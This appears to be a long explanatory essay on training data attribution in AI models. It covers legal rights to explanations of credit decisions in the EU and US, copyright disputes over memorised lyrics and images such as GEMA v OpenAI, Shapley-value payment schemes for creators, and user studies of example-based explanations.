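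In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It added that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

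The lender with the table of five could meet this standard in a few sentences by describing its bands, its use of default rates and its threshold. It could add that an applicant with less debt would have fallen into a band with a lower estimate. The five records alone would not meet the standard, because they don't show which of the applicant's own data counted or how. A list of web pages that influenced a language model would be even less useful.

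Attribution still has a supporting role because of the words "actually applied". If a lender says its model uses debts to produce a rating, but an accurate attribution method traces the rating to a news story about someone with the same name, the lender's explanation is probably false or incomplete.

CK's case also raised the question of how anyone could check such an explanation. The Vienna court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have looked for people who resembled her but scored differently, much as van Woerkom did with COMPAS. But the list would have contained other people's data. The Court of Justice held that a company that thinks the information includes such data or trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much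 the person may see. A lender would presumably have to do the same with its influential records.

A past borrower has a stronger claim to a training record than the refused applicant does. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them, partly so that they can use a separate right to correct errors. The former colleague whom the clerk recorded as a defaulter could therefore make the lender correct the entry.

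### The AI Act's right to an explanation

If a loan officer reads the model's rating and then makes the decision, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It entitles the person affected to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (Metikoš and van Domselaar, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, 2025). It applies to high-risk systems in certain fields, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

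A list of influential records would not meet this duty either. It might help explain the system's role, because an applicant would want to know that the estimate rested on only five people. But the main elements of the officer's decision would normally be facts in the applicant's file.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Just before that, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies behind them. These now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex leaves Article 86 itself unchanged.

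A lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect, because it covers only high-risk systems. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which sections to postpone and did not postpone this one. The lender could also point to the amended text, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030, but a private lender that keeps its 2026 model unchanged may be able to avoid Article 86 for years. For now, a refused applicant in Europe has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

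### Specific reasons in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score. The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

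The commentary also describes ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a points system. One is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Here is an invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Time at current address | 35 | 30 | none |

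The lender would list the applicant's debts first and their time in the job second. It uses other people's results as a baseline in the calculation, but tells the applicant only about their own file. "Borrower 17 defaulted" would not be a reason of this kind, however influential Borrower 17's record was.

A language model does not assign points, so a lender would have to find the principal reasons another way, for example by changing the debts in the application and running the model again. Regulation B has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain, but it does not require a full justification. The lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying why it should matter.

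### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people should have a right to more than these rules give them. She starts from informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to look after their interests when dealing with a powerful institution they cannot easily avoid. People who know an institution's rules can plan around them and object when an official applies them wrongly. Vredenburgh therefore defends a right to two kinds of explanation, one showing how the rules caused a decision and the other giving the reasons that justify having those rules.

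The list of past borrowers does little to help an applicant object to a decision or plan. It may expose a mistake the applicant can object to, but knowing that a stranger defaulted doesn't help with planning.

A right also places burdens on whoever has to respect it, so Vredenburgh has to show that the interest is important enough to justify them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts this framing but doubts that automated systems can provide what the right requires. She assumes that naming something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it, provided the answer suits the context. If someone steals a car, an engineer may want to know what forces broke the window, but a friend wants to know why the thief did it.

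By this standard, an influential training record is a good partial explanation for a developer looking for a fault. The applicant is more like the friend, because they want to know the reasons. Taylor thinks that much of the moral case for explanations depends on information about reasons, which may be impossible to get from an opaque system. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but it helps a single applicant less, because a lender can have excellent results overall and still refuse someone because of a typing error.

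Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to governments using the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK, which shows people what change in their data would have produced a different result. She imagines parents learning from a child protection system what they must do to get their child back, such as moving house or starting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way of judging whether the advice made sense. The explanation would help them get what they want, but only by giving the state more power over how they live. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system publicly, by standards that citizens have set through politics.

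A lender has less power than a child protection agency, since an applicant can usually try another lender. But her objection also applies to "you would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt", because the applicant still does not know whether that is a reasonable place to draw the line.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes for the legal requirement to give reasons: better decisions, a fair chance to challenge them, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision-maker. The first depends on human psychology, because a judge who has to write down reasons thinks more carefully. Using software to explain a model's output afterwards does not improve the output in this way. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations serve only the fourth purpose well, which worries them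 because an explanation that makes people accept a decision need not be true.

This seems too pessimistic where people still choose the data. A lender's staff might check their records more carefully if they knew a data protection authority could ask for the most influential ones. That would improve decisions before anyone received an explanation.

### When the question is who copied whom

A copyright case can depend on how a text or tune was created. A songwriter who sues for copying has to show that the other song derives from theirs. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow composed it anew would be an author too. Two works can therefore be identical without infringement if their authors created them independently, and the truth, wisdom or quality of the works makes no difference.

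GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court largely found for GEMA in November 2025, in the judgment reported as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). The title means roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

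The court had to decide whether the lyrics were in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on them. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were. The answers contained recognisable versions of the lyrics, and the court held that these were too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. To demonstrate this, it wrote a 13-part riddle whose combined answers gave two lines each from two of the songs. The court thought this supported GEMA, because the riddle steered the model heavily and GEMA's questions hardly steered it at all.

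LG München I did not ask for attribution scores or for retraining without the lyrics. It held that GEMA did not have to find a separate record of each song inside the model, and left open how memorisation works in detail. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a song even though compression has discarded part of the sound.

The judgment also mentions methods for cases in which nobody outside the company knows the training data. One uses **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

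$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{-1/n}.$$

Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99. The perplexity is about 1.01, and the model would produce the whole lyric about 13 per cent of the time. A probability of 0.3 per token would still be good guessing, but the perplexity would be 3.3 and the chance of producing the whole lyric about one in 10¹⁰⁵. A very low perplexity is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, although simple or repetitive texts can also be easy to predict.

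Leave-one-out scores could have been misleading here, because a popular lyric appears on many websites and each copy can score near zero. An attribution method would have to treat all the copies as a group, but the court did not need to know which copy the model had learned from.

OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

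A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a very different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its copyright claim about the outputs, and also its claim about the training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The main remaining question was whether the finished model was itself an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that Getty's pictures had altered the model's parameters during training, but she held that the model was not a copy of the pictures because it did not store or reproduce them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing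 copy".

Influence was not enough for Getty, and high attribution scores for all its photographs would not have helped. A work can influence a model through its style or a general fact it contains, and copyright protects neither. The claimant also has to show that the model or its output reproduces protected material. In Munich, the lyrics in the output were evidence of both influence and reproduction.

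### Matching a melody

The case for using attribution scores is stronger when the match is shorter or less exact. Suppose a music generator produces a melody that shares eight notes with a song in its training data, but the same eight notes occur in several folk tunes. The generator's owner could say that the phrase came from the folk tunes. Retraining without any copy of the song would directly test that defence, and an accurate attribution score would estimate the result with less computation.

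GEMA also sued the music generator company Suno and won in July 2026 before the same chamber (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The case concerned five songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the refrain of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in each song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, but had not described the melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA argued that similarities in the music must therefore have come from the model. The court ordered Suno to stop copying the works for training, storing them in the model in Germany and offering altered versions as outputs. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

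GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for one of the songs, and submitted the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. Choosing the best match from many attempts makes a coincidence more likely, so a court should ask how many attempts there were. If the chance of an accidental match is *q* each time, the chance of at least one in 176 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^{176}.$$

This is still less than two in ten thousand for a long melody with a *q* of one in a million, but it is about 83 per cent for a short phrase with a *q* of one in a hundred, so a match on the short phrase proves very little.

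### Paying creators by score

Some researchers want to use attribution to pay creators instead of proving that someone infringed their rights. Jiachen Wang, Zhun Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the income from an output by Shapley values. The players are the copyright owners, and the value of a group of owners depends on how probable the output would be for a model trained on their works. If φ*ᵢ* is the Shapley value of owner *i*, that owner's share of the money is

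$$\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}.$$

Two songs may be so similar that training on either one makes an output more probable by the same amount, and training on both adds nothing. Removing just one of them then has no effect, so a scheme based on leave-one-out effects would pay neither owner. A scheme based on Shapley values would pay each owner half, because the two songs have equal values.

The result is fair only if the scheme can recognise copies. If one owner uploads the same song again under another name, there are three interchangeable songs and that owner collects two thirds.

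Payment can tolerate much more error than a dispute about one decision. If the score for each output is typically wrong by 50 per cent, but the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the average over 10,000 outputs will typically be wrong by only half a per cent. A refused applicant is disputing a single decision, so there is nothing to average. Averaging also does not remove systematic errors, so a method that exaggerates the influence of very short texts, as some do, would keep overpaying the people who write them.

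Creators may still accept a rough formula for sharing money, because collecting societies already use such formulas. GEMA's 2025 distribution plan assigned income from AI to existing categories. But agreeing on a formula does not establish who copied what. The Munich court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and the extent of its infringing acts so that GEMA could claim damages. It did not order Suno to measure each song's contribution to the model.

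The same document can matter in both kinds of dispute. Suppose the lender's language model writes a refusal letter that repeats a page of a banking manual, and an attribution method gives the manual the highest score. If the manual's author sues, the score is evidence on a central question, whether the wording came from the manual. The quality of the manual's advice is irrelevant to that question. The refused applicant, however, needs to know whether the letter gives the real reasons for the refusal and whether those reasons fit the applicant's own debts and income. Showing that every word of the letter came from the manual would not answer either question.

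## How people respond to being shown training examples

Experiments on explanations measure whether people find them fair, trust them or act on them. The results are evidence of whether an explanation persuades people, not whether the decision it explains was justified. For example, a refusal letter can convince an applicant without giving the real reasons for the refusal, and an applicant can reject a letter even if its reasons are sound.

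Most of these experiments show people training examples that resemble the new case, without using an attribution method to choose them. Their results are only a rough guide to how people would react to influential examples, which may look nothing like the new case.

### Sarah and Claire

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how people judge automated decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every decision went against the person concerned. In one, an insurer denied its cheapest rate to Sarah, a 35-year-old who had been driving for 17 years. The researchers compared four styles of explanation.

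| Style | What the insurer tells Sarah |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Which factors raised or lowered her predicted risk, and how strongly |
| Sensitivity | She would have qualified with 10% or less of her driving at night, or 700 miles or less a month |
| Demographic | What share of various groups qualified, such as 29% of female drivers |
| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident in the following year |

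Participants rated whether they agreed with the decision and understood the process, whether the process was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

In the first study, 19 people talked through 15 cases in a laboratory. Some objected to the similar cases for the same reasons that make philosophers uneasy about statistical evidence. One participant said that Jing would not necessarily perform badly "just because Joel performed badly in the end". Another wanted to know how many past customers the company had used.

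The second study split 325 people into five groups. Each group saw 12 cases with one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference, except to ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, in the loan cases, whether the process was fair.

In the third study, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each giving a different style of explanation. This time the style affected their judgments. They rated the case-based explanation lower than the sensitivity explanation for fairness and for the factors used, and in the loan cases they thought the outcome was less deserved. They sometimes rated the case-based explanation lower than the other two styles as well.

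Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each case. If so, an applicant who approaches a single lender may not mind a letter that explains the decision by citing a past borrower, but an applicant who approaches several lenders may find that letter unfair compared with one that explains what to change.

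That preference may have more to do with how useful the explanations were than with whether they justified the decisions. One participant approved of a loan refusal partly because the explanation offered the applicant alternatives, such as borrowing less. Offering alternatives does not show that the refusal was right. The study could not have tested whether people preferred better-supported decisions, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, without using a real model.

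People who said they understood the process also tended to say that the outcome was deserved (rank correlation 0.36). The researchers had not expected this link. It does not show that understanding made people more accepting, but a lender that wanted fewer complaints would have an obvious reason to find out whether it does.

### Twenty-two identical defendants

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (*Explaining Models*, 2019) generated the same four styles of explanation from a real model. They trained it on records of 4,222 people from the Florida reoffending data and recruited 160 online workers, who each judged six predictions. The case-based explanation usually gave the number of people in the training data with exactly the same features as the defendant, and the percentage of them who had the predicted outcome.

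Participants tended to rate explanations based on training examples as less fair than the two styles that described the model as a whole, although the differences fell just short of statistical significance. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant "to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom only a little over half had reoffended.

The objection is valid but limited. If 12 of the 22 reoffended and 10 did not, then by the measure used earlier for the lender's records, this favours a true rate of 0.6 over one of 0.4 by a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25. But the model was a regression fitted to all 4,222 people, so its prediction was not based on those 22 alone. The participant had found a weakness in the explanation, but the prediction might have been better supported than the explanation suggested.

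For 16 per cent of the people in the test data, the similar cases contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of those with identical features had the predicted outcome. A lender that used this format would occasionally give an applicant evidence against its own decision. That would help the applicant contest the refusal, but it also gives the lender a motive to choose another format.

Dodge and colleagues also included predictions that would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. Participants rated these as less fair, especially when shown a sensitivity explanation stating outright that race had made the difference. But such explanations did not lower the ratings of the roughly one third of participants who considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it. Whether a model's use of race is justified does not depend on who is rating it, so the ratings cannot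 settle that question.

### Whether examples help people catch mistakes

A loan officer who uses a model needs to know when to overrule it. *Trust* here means a willingness to rely on a system, and *reliance* means what people actually do. *Show me the evidence* (2026) applies this distinction to fact-checking. Someone who accepts a wrong output relies on the system too much.

Few experiments have tested influential examples in particular. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, describes them as more relevant to the model than similar examples but harder to interpret, and calls for user studies. *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that used real influence functions. The 22 participants played managers at a water company who had to decide whether to replace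 pipes that a neural network predicted would fail. In different tasks they saw the ten past pipes with the highest influence on the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither.

Seeing the top ten examples raised trust when participants knew that the model was 90 per cent accurate. When they knew it was 55 per cent accurate, the lists had no detectable effect, which is reassuring. But Zhou and colleagues measured trust and did not report whether people made better decisions. If the top ten were the pipes that most pushed the model towards predicting failure, they would have seemed to support that prediction even when it was wrong, just as the lender could list ten defaults for almost anyone.

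Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured accuracy. They asked 26 people to predict either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job someone had based on a short biography. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a model's answer, explained either by the weight of each feature or by the two most similar training examples, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

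| Help given | Correct answers, income | Correct answers, jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model's answer and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Model's answer and two similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown training examples did better than either people or the model alone. When the model was wrong, seeing feature weights made people less accurate than they had been without help, but seeing examples did not.

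The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing participants that the model had made mistakes about similar people, which an influence score does not show. Across both tasks, participants with examples faced 78 cases in which the model was wrong. They gave the right answer in 20 of the 23 cases where the model had also been wrong about both similar examples, but in only 9 of the 33 where it had been right about both.

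A lender could add that information by listing the model's prediction beside each past borrower's actual outcome. This would work poorly for a model that had nearly memorised its training data, because it would be right about almost every borrower listed. Listing past borrowers who were not in the training data would be better, because it would provide a small test of the model's reliability on similar people.

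The study was small and exploratory, and most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than feature-based explanations to help people rely on a model appropriately. The two studies used different kinds of examples and different tasks, so it is unclear when examples help.

### Documents offered as sources

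A language model's training examples are documents, and the most closely related experiments test how people respond to sources and written explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people on factual questions. Adding supporting details to an answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Providing sources made them rely less on wrong answers.

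*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar drawback with written explanations. Participants followed a model's predictions more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not detectably improve.

Stated trust and behaviour also do not always change together. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an answer to evidence from research papers. Participants said they trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust in answers to factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored the sources for subjective ones. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *Signals, Evidence,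 and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

Sources help when a reader can open them and check whether they support the answer. Many of the training documents that influence an output contain nothing a reader could check it against, but listing them might still make a refusal look well researched.

### What developers want from attribution

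*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning, in fields such as health and human resources, about what they would use attribution for. None of them had heard of it. Those who built models regarded training data as the main thing they could change to fix an error. Those who only used a model at work generally had little interest in the data, or no time to look into it. Only four of the ten were users of this kind, and none was interviewed as someone a model had made a decision about, so the interviews are weak evidence about what a rejected applicant would want.

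The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, who tried a mock debugging tool on a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. For each model's error, the developers chose whether the tool should rank training examples by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight. They also chose how many examples to see, from one to ten.

No developer chose to see a single example or asked for the standard leave-one-out score. In 64 per cent of the choices, developers asked for ten examples, the maximum. They chose removal 38 per cent of the time, extra weight 39 per cent and relabelling 23 per cent.

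Their written answers help explain the variety. Developers usually had a hypothesis about what had caused an error and wanted information that matched it. A developer who suspects that the credit data contain too few young borrowers, for example, has little use for a list of records to delete. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the setting artificial. A developer with a wrong hypothesis can discover the mistake by changing the data and retraining the model, but an applicant who forms a wrong idea from the same examples usually has no way to find out.

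### One tiger, two explanations

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that sorts pictures of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. The model correctly labels a cat as a carnivore, and an attribution method identifies a training picture of a tiger as influential. A reader may easily conclude that the model noticed that cats and tigers belong to the same family.

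The model then wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same picture of the tiger. The reader may now treat the tiger as a contrast and look for a difference, such as the lion's lack of stripes. The reader has supplied this difference, as well as the resemblance that seemed to explain the right answer, because the score measures the picture's effect without identifying what the model learned from it.

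A plus or minus sign on the score would help a little by showing whether the tiger example had moved the model towards or away from its answer about the lion, but the reader would still have to guess which feature of the tiger mattered.

Loan records also leave people guessing which details mattered to the model. Suppose a lender shows a refused applicant the record of a self-employed borrower who had large debts and defaulted. An applicant with large debts will probably blame the debts, while one who is self-employed may blame the type of work. An approved applicant shown the same record may conclude that having smaller debts made the difference. All three may find the record convincing and still be wrong about why the model decided as it did.

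Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people question a system repeatedly, so that they can test and correct their idea of how it works. The applicant who blames the debts could ask the lender to rerun the application with smaller ones.
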